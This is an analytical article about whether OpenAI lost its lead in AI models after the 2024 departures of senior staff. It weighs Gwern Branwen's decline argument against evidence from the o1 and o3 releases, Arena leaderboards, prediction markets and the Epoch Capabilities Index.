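# Did OpenAI lose its lead after its 2024 departures? The debate among outside analysts

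## Who left OpenAI in 2024, and where the company stood

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Eleven people founded it as a nonprofit in December 2015. In 2024 it lost its chief scientist, its chief technology officer, its chief research officer and several other senior researchers, while Google, Anthropic, Meta and others were releasing models close to its own in quality. Outside analysts have argued since then over whether OpenAI lost its lead and, if so, whether the departures were the reason.

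The exits followed a crisis in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days under pressure from investors and employees. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, joined in the dismissal and soon apologised for it. He lost his board seat but kept his post. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, described Sutskever as barely visible over the next six months.

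### The departures in order

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was not a safety researcher, left in February 2024. He joined Anthropic, a rival laboratory, two years later, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). Three people who worked on safety had also left by mid-May 2024. William Saunders left early in the year, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April, and OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information.

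On 14 May OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki, its director of research, would succeed him as chief scientist. Jan Leike resigned within hours. He and Sutskever had led the "superalignment" team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways for people to keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and went to Anthropic. Sutskever, by contrast, praised the company's direction and Pachocki as he left, and founded the startup Safe Superintelligence.

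Three more senior people left OpenAI or took leave in August, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (2024). John Schulman, a co-founder who had helped launch ChatGPT, moved to Anthropic. Peter Deng, vice president of consumer product, also left. Greg Brockman, the president and another co-founder, began a sabbatical that he said would last until the end of the year. Schulman said he wanted to focus on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) and return to hands-on technical work. He denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research. He stayed at Anthropic for only about five months, according to Goldman's *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup* (2025).

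The most abrupt losses came on 25 September, when Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, announced that they were leaving. Altman told staff that the decisions were amicable and uncoordinated, but acknowledged that their suddenness was not natural, as Hetzner reported in *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (2024). By then only three of the 11 founders remained, and one of them, Brockman, was on leave.

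Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on their readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work), left in October. His *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* explained that he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry, though he still encouraged most people to work at OpenAI. Lilian Weng, vice president for research and safety, also left late in the year. In December, news emerged that Alec Radford was leaving to do independent research while continuing to collaborate with OpenAI and other developers. Radford held no executive title, but according to the online encyclopedia IQ.wiki, he had worked on the GPT series from its beginnings, and on the image generator DALL-E and the speech recogniser Whisper.

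Durk Kingma, an OpenAI co-founder, is often listed among the 2024 departures, but he left for Google in 2018, as Digital Watch noted in *Former OpenAI leader Durk Kingma joins Anthropic*. When he joined Anthropic in October 2024, Quinn wrongly reported in *Another OpenAI Co-founder Joins Anthropic Amid Exec Exodus* that he was leaving OpenAI to do so.

In February 2025, Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab with Andrew Tulloch and her former OpenAI colleagues Schulman, Zoph, Weng and Luke Metz, as Neowin recounted in *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move*. Among the senior figures, only Leike and Schulman went straight to an established competitor, while Sutskever and Murati built new companies from scratch.

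### How a model is made

Knowing how a language model is built helps in judging how much each departure could have hurt OpenAI. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model processes a very large collection of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Over trillions of repetitions, the model picks up grammar, facts and some ability to solve problems. A second stage, post-training, turns this predictor into a usable assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits post-training with making GPT-4 more factual and better at behaving as its developers wanted.

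Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and is trained towards the ones that score well. According to The Decoder, labs have more recently used it to improve mathematics and coding. This work led to reasoning models, which learn to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Their developers can therefore get better results by using more computing power when the model answers, not only during training. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, the month Murati, McGrew and Zoph left. Noam Brown, who helped build it, told Sequoia Capital that it had taken years of research, much of which had not worked out.

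A laboratory can be weak at one stage of training and strong at another. Losing someone who knew how to run large pre-training jobs would affect different models, and at a different time, than losing someone who ran post-training.

### Model builders, safety staff and managers

Commentators in 2024 tended to count all the departures together, although some of those who left had built models, some had worked on safety or policy, and some had mainly managed other people. A few had done more than one of these jobs. The best public evidence of who built what is OpenAI's published credits for o1, which the table below combines with press accounts of each person's work.

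| Person | Building models | Safety or policy | Management | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | "Foundational contributor" to o1 | Co-led superalignment | Chief scientist | OpenAI; Hetzner |
| Jan Leike | – | Co-led superalignment | – | Hetzner |
| John Schulman | Helped launch ChatGPT | Left to focus on alignment | – | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Mira Murati | – | – | Chief technology officer; executive leadership on o1 | Hetzner; OpenAI |
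| Bob McGrew | – | – | Chief research officer; executive leadership on o1 | Hetzner; OpenAI |
| Lilian Weng | Supporting leadership on o1 | Safety leadership on o1 | Vice president | OpenAI |
| Miles Brundage | – | Policy research and AGI readiness | Led both teams | Brundage |
| Alec Radford | GPT series, DALL-E, Whisper | – | – | IQ.wiki |

OpenAI credited Zoph on o1 as an executive, for "organization". But the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026) that he had also run the post-training team from day to day, which puts him closer to model development than his title suggests. Murati had a broader job and handled much of the company's daily operations, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Only one person is left from this iconic photo* (2024).

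The most quoted number about the departures covers only safety staff. Kokotajlo told Goldman, for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety, only about 16 remained by August. He was counting those who studied the long-term dangers of very powerful systems, not the employees who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. The count was his own, and OpenAI's reply gave no figure. Within a month Hetzner was repeating his count as half of the company's "AI safety staff", a wider group than Kokotajlo had described. The figure does not measure OpenAI's ability to train models, though it has some bearing on it. Goldman pointed out that AGI safety researchers had produced some of the best methods for controlling current models, and her list of departures includes Schulman.

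The people who stayed matter as much to the debate as those who left. Pachocki had led the development of GPT-4, and Altman singled him out as the driving force behind its pre-training, Analytics India Magazine reported when the model came out. OpenAI named seven leaders of the reasoning research behind o1, including Pachocki, Mark Chen and Jerry Tworek, the overall lead. None of the seven left in 2024. The o1 credits list Sutskever as one of 21 foundational contributors and don't include Schulman or Radford.

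On this evidence, OpenAI kept most of the leaders of its newest line of research and lost more from its executive ranks and safety teams. But the credits are limited evidence, because OpenAI wrote them and they cover only one model. They also don't show how much any one person's judgement mattered, or what a researcher like Radford might have contributed to the next large pre-training run.

Another weakness of counting exits is that it ignores how quickly OpenAI was hiring. Fortune (2026) put the growth of OpenAI's research and engineering staff at roughly 97 percent a year, against 27 percent for Google DeepMind, which started from a much larger base. At that rate, a company can lose dozens of researchers and still end the year with far more than it had. Headcount does not measure whether the newcomers were as good as the people they replaced.

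### Who came back

Brockman returned in November 2024 after a three-month leave of absence, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Co-Founder Returns to Startup After Monthslong Leave* (2024). Lists that count him among the people OpenAI lost were out of date by the end of that year.

The next returns came more than a year later, in January 2026, when Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, another former OpenAI researcher, left Thinking Machines for OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, noted that Zoph would report to Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, and not to Chen, its head of research. The other two would report to Zoph. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* later described Zoph as head of enterprise sales, so he does not seem to have returned to his former work on post-training. By June he was leaving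 OpenAI for a second time, as Axios reported in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). In August he joined Google DeepMind as a vice president of research, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat (2026), in *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*.

Weng returned to OpenAI at the end of July 2026. According to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*, she had stepped down from Thinking Machines because the workload was damaging her health, and OpenAI confirmed her return almost immediately. Her new work was on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026), found no sign that she first left OpenAI in 2024 because of a dispute over research or principles.

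These returns came too late to affect the period that analysts argue about most. Throughout 2025, Brockman was the only one of the well-known absentees who had returned. By the time Zoph and Weng came back, OpenAI was losing people who had stayed through 2024. Tworek's exit became public in January 2026. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* that he wanted to try research that was hard to do at OpenAI. Max Schwarzer, one of o1's foundational contributors, left the same year. OpenAI also gained Noam Shazeer, who moved from Google DeepMind in June. He had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design underlying modern language models.

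### OpenAI's position in spring 2024

Some analysts doubted OpenAI's lead before Sutskever resigned. On 7 May 2024 the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis published *OpenAI Is Doomed?* by Patel and Nishball. They wrote that many firms were already "within spitting distance" of the latest GPT-4 in the ratings of what is now Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers. Some rivals were ahead in particular respects, such as handling video or longer texts.

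Patel and Nishball expected the rest of the gap to close because rivals could buy what they needed to catch up. With enough computing power, they argued, the largest technology companies could match GPT-4. Meta was about to do so with a version of Llama 3 that anyone could download. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that they judged not far behind GPT-4, although training it had taken about a twentieth as much computation. Google was rapidly building its own AI chips, and both Google and Meta could offer an assistant to billions of existing users.

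They saw Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, as the greatest danger. Microsoft was spending more than $10 billion on data centres for OpenAI, but OpenAI's board could declare at any time that the company had achieved AGI, and Microsoft would then have no right to the resulting technology. Microsoft was therefore training its own GPT-4-class model and planning a cluster of 100,000 chips for its internal team, five times the size of the one that trained GPT-4.

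The title was partly a provocation. Patel and Nishball said they were playing devil's advocate and did not believe OpenAI was doomed, since its next generation of models was still to come. Some of their case rested on forecasts and rumours about unreleased models. The votes compared rivals with a model family that OpenAI had introduced 14 months earlier, so they showed how close rivals had come to OpenAI's public products, but not to what it had in development. OpenAI announced a new flagship, GPT-4o, on 13 May.

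Sutskever left one day after that announcement, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Stepping Down* confirms, and a week after the SemiAnalysis article. Schulman left three months later and Murati more than four. Rivals had drawn close to GPT-4 on user votes before any of the three left, so their departures cannot explain it. Someone who blames the loss of Sutskever could reply that he had largely withdrawn from view in November 2023, so his influence may have faded well before he resigned. That would move the start of the supposed damage back six months, but his absence would still have had little time to affect the quality of GPT-4's competitors, whose progress depended mostly on their own researchers and computing power. The departures could more plausibly have affected OpenAI's later work, particularly whether its next large model would restore the lead GPT-4 once had.

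## The argument that the departures would cost OpenAI its lead

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist known for writing about how AI models improve with size, made the fullest case that losing these people would eventually hurt OpenAI. In *Is OpenAI OK?*, he asked whether the company had lost the qualities that once put it ahead, and how outsiders could tell.

Gwern dates the essay to 19 June 2024, five weeks after Sutskever resigned, in *Blog Posts*, an index of his own writing, but he kept editing it after that. The current text mentions Durk Kingma's move to Anthropic in October 2024 and describes OpenAI's powers over employees' shares as of 16 July 2025. The main argument starts from Sutskever's exit and probably dates from June 2024, when Schulman, Murati, McGrew, Zoph and Radford all still worked at OpenAI. Some of the examples are later, so they can't count as successful predictions.

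### Gwern's argument

Gwern argues that in 2020 OpenAI had far fewer resources than DeepMind, Google Brain or Facebook's AI laboratory, but better research taste, the ability to pick directions that will work before anyone has proved them. It bet heavily on two ideas just as they began to produce results. One was unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled text. The other was scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors fall predictably as computing power, data and model size increase. He credits the bet to a small group that included Radford, Sutskever, Jared Kaplan, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and, as a sympathiser, Karpathy. Without such people, he says, OpenAI has little to protect it from competitors.

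By June 2024 everyone Gwern names except Radford had left OpenAI, but only Sutskever and Karpathy left that year. Amodei and Kaplan had left by 2021 to found Anthropic, and Christiano left at about the same time. Gwern himself estimates that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 around August 2022, so it built its most admired model after losing half the people he names. He answers that GPT-4 applied an idea they had already proved.

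He argued that once scaling had worked with GPT-3, repeating it depended more on money and competent engineering than on judgement. OpenAI had become a large company and could supply both. It could therefore keep scaling for a long time, with better products and rising revenue, and then miss the next major idea because nobody still there recognised it. He presumed that OpenAI had settled its plans for GPT-5 before the board crisis of November 2023, and wondered whether it had enough prototyped ideas for a GPT-6.

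Gwern doubted that OpenAI could simply hire new people with good taste, partly because of how he thought the company treated its staff. He wrote that managers policed leaks and could threaten the shares of people who left, so employees no longer felt safe to speak up, and that careerists were replacing the researchers who had gone. He also thought that driving out safety researchers would damage the models. They had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer and which made chatbots far more useful. In his view, a company that pushed such people out was "eating [its] seed-corn", even if it might ship products faster for a while.

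Gwern ended by describing two possible worlds. In one, OpenAI has lost many good researchers but keeps outpacing everyone. In the other, it is like a victim of radiation poisoning who still looks well but is already doomed. He thought few possibilities lay between these two. He left out an important one, in which OpenAI stays healthy but rivals catch up because they have the money and the chips. Patel and Nishball had described something close to this a month earlier. A reader who accepts only Gwern's two worlds will take any loss of the lead as proof of internal decline.

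### The signs of decline

Gwern thought OpenAI was already showing signs of decline. It had published few important ideas in recent years, and GPT-4o did well on benchmarks but pleased users less. The company had not fixed old flaws, such as the way its models break text into tokens, which made it hard for them to count the r's in "strawberry". ChatGPT's prose was bland compared with that of Claude, which Anthropic had built with much less capital. He expected ambitious researchers to go to Anthropic, Google or small startups, and he expected that outsiders would eventually be unable to excuse a weak period by saying OpenAI's next release was due.

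Most of these signs are matters of judgement, and a healthy company might show some of them too. For example, a laboratory with close competitors has good reason to publish less. Staff movement is easier to count. Fortune (2025) reported figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. This fits Gwern's expectation that OpenAI would become "just another place to work". But the figures are weak evidence about the senior researchers on whom his argument rests, since they had joined much earlier. Gwern also counted Kingma's move as a sign, but Kingma was not one of OpenAI's 2024 losses.

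Gwern also expected the shift to be irreversible, which looks too strong. Several people who left in 2024 came back, though not all of them stayed. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading laboratories as a single connected system that hires from the same small pool of researchers. In such a system, a company that loses people can hire others. OpenAI still had trouble keeping its managers. Fortune (2026) reported that applications head Fidji Simo, safety head Johannes Heidecke and long-serving executive Brad Lightcap all left or stepped down that summer.

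### How much would missing the next idea cost?

The weakest step in the argument is probably the last, that a new idea will transform the field and a lab slow to recognize it will fall behind. A reader suggested to Gwern that further progress might depend mostly on engineering, data and influence over regulation. He replied that even a "braindead" OpenAI might reach AGI by spending enough on the existing approach, but would not necessarily be first. He saw no reason to think the current way of scaling was the best one, and he thought a company without taste would adopt a better one only after someone else had proved it. He pointed out that Baidu's researchers published the first modern paper on scaling laws, but Baidu did not become a leader as a result.

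McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, doubts that there will be another idea that important. In the Sequoia Capital interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he named three fundamental concepts: language models built on transformers, large-scale pre-training, and reasoning. He expected that someone looking back from 2035 would find no new concept of equal importance, which would mean that OpenAI has no comparable breakthrough left to miss.

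McGrew added that reasoning had spread from OpenAI to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within a few months, although OpenAI had worked on it for years. This counts against Gwern's argument, because when ideas spread so fast, a laboratory with poor taste can catch up by copying, and missing a breakthrough delays it by only months. Gwern could reply that the other companies were by then watching for the next breakthrough, whereas in 2020 most of them had ignored scaling until after GPT-3. But that suggests taste mattered more in 2020 than it does now.

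Tworek, who led the reasoning research and left in January 2026, thinks the field needs new ideas. He told an interviewer that models must learn continuously from new data before AGI is possible, and that he wanted to explore alternatives to the transformer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. People close to him told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, in an article republished by The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, reportedly disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought the existing design was more promising.

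This is the kind of decision that worried Gwern, but nobody can yet say which man had the better judgement. After the 2024 departures, OpenAI still had Tworek to propose a new direction, and the company turned him down.

### What journalists and investors claimed

Reporters in autumn 2024 were more cautious about what the departures had caused than their headlines suggested. The day after Murati, McGrew and Zoph announced their exits, Palazzolo and Huang wrote in The Information that OpenAI's "technical bench looks quite different than it did a year ago". They added that rivals were often close behind, despite the recent release of o1-preview, but did not say that one observation explained the other.

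Hetzner reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called a $150 billion valuation for OpenAI "absolutely insane" and said investors should be asking what was going on. Marcus saw the exits as a warning of trouble but didn't say what kind. He was criticizing the company's valuation and made no forecast about its models.

Investors paid slightly more than that price. On 2 October, a week after the exits, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, roughly double the February figure, according to *IT’S OFFICIAL* (Mathews, 2024). The investors evidently did not think the company was finished, but this is weak evidence against Gwern. OpenAI had been negotiating at about $150 billion before the news broke, and Palazzolo and Huang wondered whether the investors had known the departures were coming. Gwern had also said that a declining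 OpenAI would report ever larger financial numbers.

Investors might also value something other than a research lead. Jenny Xiao, a former OpenAI researcher who became a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital, told the Financial Times in 2026 that whether OpenAI had the best model was "the wrong question". She thought the habits of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users now protected the company from competitors.

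Business Insider came closer to a prediction in October 2024, when Russell and Bergman spoke to half a dozen recruiters and technology investors for *OpenAI's rivals are on the prowl after an exodus of high-level executives*. These people said that internal conflict was making it easier for startups to hire OpenAI's technical staff. The article suggested that the brain drain might be only beginning and that the exits could shake people's confidence in OpenAI's ability to stay ahead of Google and Anthropic. No one in the article directly claimed that the departures would affect OpenAI's models. The recruiter Alex Klein came closest, saying that OpenAI had lost the people who were building its technology.

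Many of these sources had an interest in the story. Recruiters earn money when people change jobs. Two of the investors, Tim Tully and Matt Murphy, were partners at Menlo Ventures, which had put money into Anthropic, and the founders of Glean and Perplexity were looking for the same kind of engineers. The article also gives two reasons for the exits that don't imply OpenAI's research was failing. OpenAI was already so valuable that a recent recruit's shares might not rise much further, and some of the best engineers preferred small companies where they could have more influence.

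The argument returned in the summer of 2025, when Meta recruited about ten people from OpenAI. The losses were not trivial, since one of the recruits, Trapit Bansal, had helped create OpenAI's reasoning models with Sutskever. In *OpenAI Is in Trouble (For Real This Time)*, Romero (2025), who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, predicted that OpenAI would slowly descend into "innovative irrelevance" if Altman's critics had left and those who remained were afraid to contradict him. Romero worried more about the loss of dissent than the loss of taste.

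Romero raised the best objection to his own forecast. He listed a crisis at OpenAI in almost every year since 2019, including the Anthropic founders' exit and the 2024 departures, and wrote that the company had come out of each one stronger. He reasoned that if the 2024 departures hadn't destroyed OpenAI, losing ten people from a staff of more than 3,000 wouldn't either. Like Gwern, he gave no date for his prediction.

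By 2026 some accounts treated the departures as a result of OpenAI's problems rather than the cause. According to The Irish Times article, which drew on ten current and former employees, competition from Google and Anthropic led OpenAI to move resources from experimental research to ChatGPT, and this drove researchers away. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected that description and said long-term research still took up most of the company's computing power and investment. Tworek, who knew the research well and had recently lost an argument about it, took a similar view to the article's in his interview with The Decoder. He thought Google had caught up because OpenAI made mistakes and moved too slowly, though he also credited Google with good decisions. He said departures were sometimes symptoms of deeper problems, but was vague about what those problems were.

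### o1 and o3 as counterexamples

OpenAI's next releases are surprising if it had lost its taste by mid-2024. It launched o1 on 12 September (Metz 2024), 13 days before that month's exits. Results for a successor called o3 followed on 20 December (Willison 2024), on a set of abstract puzzles designed to test whether a system can handle unfamiliar tasks. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, the group behind the test, called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase". OpenAI had apparently found the next major idea and released it before its rivals did.

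A defender of Gwern's argument can reply that OpenAI found the idea behind its reasoning models before most of the people left. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI was starting to experiment with extra computation at answering time just after it trained GPT-3, and that it began developing reasoning in earnest in 2021. Altman wrote in a blog post that Pachocki and Szymon Sidor drove the initial ideas together with Sutskever and Lukasz Kaiser. OpenAI's published credits for o1 also include Sutskever. Gwern's essay made an exception for this work, calling Q*, an early name for the reasoning project, "possibly even great", though he added that many of those responsible for OpenAI's good ideas had left or had never worked there.

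The o3 results came after the departures, but they aren't a much better test of the argument. McGrew said the most interesting difference between o1-preview and the finished o3 was that o3 could use tools while it reasoned. The team had wanted this when it trained o1 but needed time to build it. Gwern later described another route from one model to the next, in a comment that Willison (2025) quoted that January. Whenever o1 solves a problem, its developers can remove the dead ends from its reasoning and train a successor on the clean solution. On either account, OpenAI could have developed o3 from o1 without a new insight.

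However, the history of OpenAI's reasoning models counts against part of Gwern's case. McGrew says OpenAI developed them after the Anthropic founders left, so the company had already lost several of the people Gwern most admired and still picked the next big idea. Three of the four researchers Altman credits with starting the work (Pachocki, Sidor and Kaiser) stayed through 2024. Gwern seems to have underestimated how much research taste remained at OpenAI, though o1 is not evidence of how losing Sutskever would affect projects begun later.

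### A prediction without a date

Gwern's story is useful as an alternative way to read the news, which is how he offered it. It has a serious flaw as a forecast, because he never said how long the decline would stay hidden. Good results in 2024 or 2025 could therefore come from either a healthy OpenAI or a failing one that is still relying on old ideas.

Some invented numbers show how much the assumed delay before a decline becomes visible matters. Suppose someone starts out thinking that OpenAI is equally likely to be healthy or failing, and that a healthy OpenAI has a 90 percent chance of two good years. If a failing OpenAI has only a 50 percent chance, then seeing two good years should cut the probability of failure from 50 percent to about 36 percent (0.25 divided by 0.70). But if the decline always takes more than two years to show, a failing OpenAI is certain to have two good years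 as well, and seeing them raises the probability of failure slightly, to about 53 percent. Someone who lengthens the assumed delay after each success can therefore keep believing that OpenAI is failing.

The essay's closest thing to a deadline is its remark about GPT-6, but OpenAI decides which model gets that name. To be testable, the prediction needed a date and a measure. For example, Gwern could have predicted in June 2024 that by the end of 2026 a rival would be the first to release the next training method that every leading laboratory adopted, and that OpenAI would need more than six months to match it. OpenAI's reasoning models would have refuted that prediction within a year, unless he had excluded projects already under way.

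Even if such a forecast had come true, it wouldn't have shown that the departures were responsible, because a rival might have found the method first anyway. Testing whether they were responsible requires comparing OpenAI's own teams. OpenAI kept its reasoning leaders through 2024 but lost Zoph from post-training, so if the departures were the problem, post-training should have suffered more than reasoning. Problems in pre-training are harder to blame on the departures, because by Altman's account Pachocki and Sidor had led that work on GPT-4, and both were still at OpenAI when its next large model ran into trouble.

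## What leaderboards, indices and prediction markets showed

Whether OpenAI fell behind after 2024 depends on the measure. OpenAI held first place for most of 2025 on an index that pools many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Google was first in November 2025 on the best-known ranking by users' votes. Anthropic did better at long coding tasks than on the pooled index. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Forecasters also put odds on which company would have the best model, but they defined "best" by the same user votes, so their odds are not a separate measure.

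### How Arena ranks models

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that Arena's users can also choose a tie or "both are bad", and that they learn the two models' names only after voting, so a company's reputation can't sway them.

A simple count of wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how it works. The method gives every model a score and looks for the set of scores that best fits all the votes. On the scale that Arena publishes, the chance that model A beats model B is:

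P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

If A has 1366 points and B has 1346, B's score minus A's, divided by 400, is −0.05. 10 to the power of −0.05 is about 0.89, so A's chance of winning a vote is 1/1.89, or 53 percent. A model with a 20-point lead would therefore lose 47 of every 100 votes that were not ties. A model with a 100-point lead would win only 64.

Arena's ranks allow for uncertainty in the scores. A model drops one place for each rival whose range of plausible scores lies entirely above its own. Several companies can therefore share first place.

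*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Google model reached the top position on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it a day later. By 5 December OpenAI was first again with 1366 points.

### The dispute over Arena's fairness

Singh and colleagues argued that Arena favoured a few large companies, which could test several unreleased versions of a model under hidden names and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The best score tends to be too high, because the winning version was probably lucky as well as good. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to show how much luck could matter. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

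The researchers also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of Arena's data and Google 19.2 percent. A company can use such data to train its models to please Arena's voters.

Arena replied that it let any developer test as many versions as its systems could handle, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It said the two identical copies had scored within the normal margin of error. It calculated that testing 50 versions and keeping the best adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since most of the critics worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and Arena was defending its own product.

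Even 11 points could decide first place between two close models. But OpenAI and Google both had plenty of data, so the dispute matters less for comparing them with each other than for comparing either with a small developer. If private testing favored either company, it probably favored Google, since Arena's reply implies that OpenAI tested only three or four unreleased versions in early 2025.

### What forecasters expected

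The forecasting site Good Judgment Open asked in December 2024 which company would be first on Arena on 14 November 2025. OpenAI led when the question opened, and Google led when it closed. The crowd's final forecast in *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) gave Google a 93 percent chance and OpenAI 3 percent. Forecasters could see the current ranking until the end, so the final forecast isn't evidence of unusual foresight.

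Opinion on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, moved in the same direction. An early version of Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*, apparently from around the start of that year, had 65 traders, with OpenAI at 60 percent and Google at 16. At 100 traders, Google was at 34 percent and OpenAI at 25. One trader, writing almost nine months before the deadline, thought Google was overpriced "just from 1 banger release", probably Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out that spring. At 166 traders, as the December release of GPT-5.2 approached, Google was at 82 percent and OpenAI at 12.

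The timing weakens the case for blaming the departures. Sutskever, Schulman, Murati and McGrew had probably all left before the early version, yet traders still favoured OpenAI. They seem to have changed their minds when Google released a strong model.

The forecasts are not independent evidence about which company had the best model, because they were predictions of Arena results. Manifold's market copied the result of a market on Kalshi, a real-money exchange, and the Kalshi market used Arena's ranks. Another market, for the end of August 2025, used Arena's scores without the site's correction for the length and formatting of answers, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*. If Google and OpenAI had tied, that market would have paid out on Google because it comes first alphabetically, whereas under Kalshi's rules neither company would have won.

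A trader could also bet heavily on Google without thinking its research was better. One Manifold user considered the two companies "neck-and-neck" and expected the winner to be whichever released a model closest to 31 December. The user also thought Google released models slightly more often and cared more about the leaderboard.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures how well models perform on tests, not how much users like their answers. Epoch AI, a research institute, built it because developers rarely run every model on the same benchmarks and models soon score close to 100 percent on the easier ones. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams.

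Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability score, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected result on a benchmark is:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50 percent. The slope sets how quickly results improve as capability rises. Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from published results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

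For example, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. OpenAI's o1, with an ECI of 142.67, has an expected score of 36 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an ECI of 144.63, has an expected score of 46 percent. On WeirdML, which has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, the expected scores are 45 and 48 percent. A two-point ECI lead can therefore be much easier to notice on some benchmarks than on others.

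### Who held the ECI record

The table shows every model that set a record between OpenAI's first reasoning models and the end of 2025. The scores come from data Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. The range is Epoch's 90 percent range for each score, and the last column gives the number of days until another model took the record or the year ended.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | Range | Days on top |
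|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sept 2024 | 136.64 | 132.97–138.02 | 96 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 140.92–143.72 | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 142.62–147.29 | 16 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 145.34–148.51 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 | 145.97–151.30 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | fixed | 61 |
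| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 148.88–152.47 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 151.28–155.05 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 153.04–157.24 | 20 |

OpenAI was out of first place for 39 of these 475 days, or about 8 percent. It had trailed for longer in the summer of 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record for 84 days until o1-mini came out. Most of the best-known researchers who left OpenAI that year were still there when those 84 days began.

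The ECI and Arena could have different leaders on the same day. On 14 November 2025, when Google won the Good Judgment Open question, OpenAI held the ECI record with GPT-5 Pro, more than four points ahead of Google's best released model on the index. Conversely, OpenAI's Arena leader in December 2024 was an updated GPT-4o, but the GPT-4o version with the same release date has an ECI of 129.36, about five points below Anthropic's best model at the time.

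The count of 39 days is inexact. The score ranges of Google's two record-setters overlap with those of the OpenAI models they displaced, so the order could be wrong. Epoch also recalculates all scores when new results arrive, which changes earlier ones. A previous calculation, which covered models up to December 2025, put Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 and GPT-5.2 at 152.03. It also dated Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9 April. On those figures, Google led for 50 days and was still ahead at the end of the year.

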